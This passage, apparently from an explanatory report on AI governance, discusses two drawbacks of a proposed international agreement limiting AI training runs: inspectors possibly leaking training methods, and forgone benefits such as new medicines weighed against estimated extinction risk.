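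Inspection could leak recipes. Developers would have to let international inspectors examine their training code and data before every medium-sized run, and the technical body would share information about those runs with the American and Chinese governments. Inspectors could not take copies, but they could remember what they had read. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the agreement's drawbacks. Leaks would do less damage if developers followed the rules, because these runs could use only methods already on the approved list.

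People would also go without the benefits of better AI, perhaps including new medicines, for as long as the agreement lasted. Scher and colleagues accept this loss. They note that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and argue that nobody would tolerate such odds from a nuclear power station. They also doubt that a five-year pause would be enough, and would want to see safety researchers solve problems for years before lifting the limits. Someone who thought the risk was one in 10,000 could reasonably consider it too small to justify decades of lost progress. That person might still support a less restrictive measure, such as asking laboratories not to publish methods that greatly reduce the compute needed for training.
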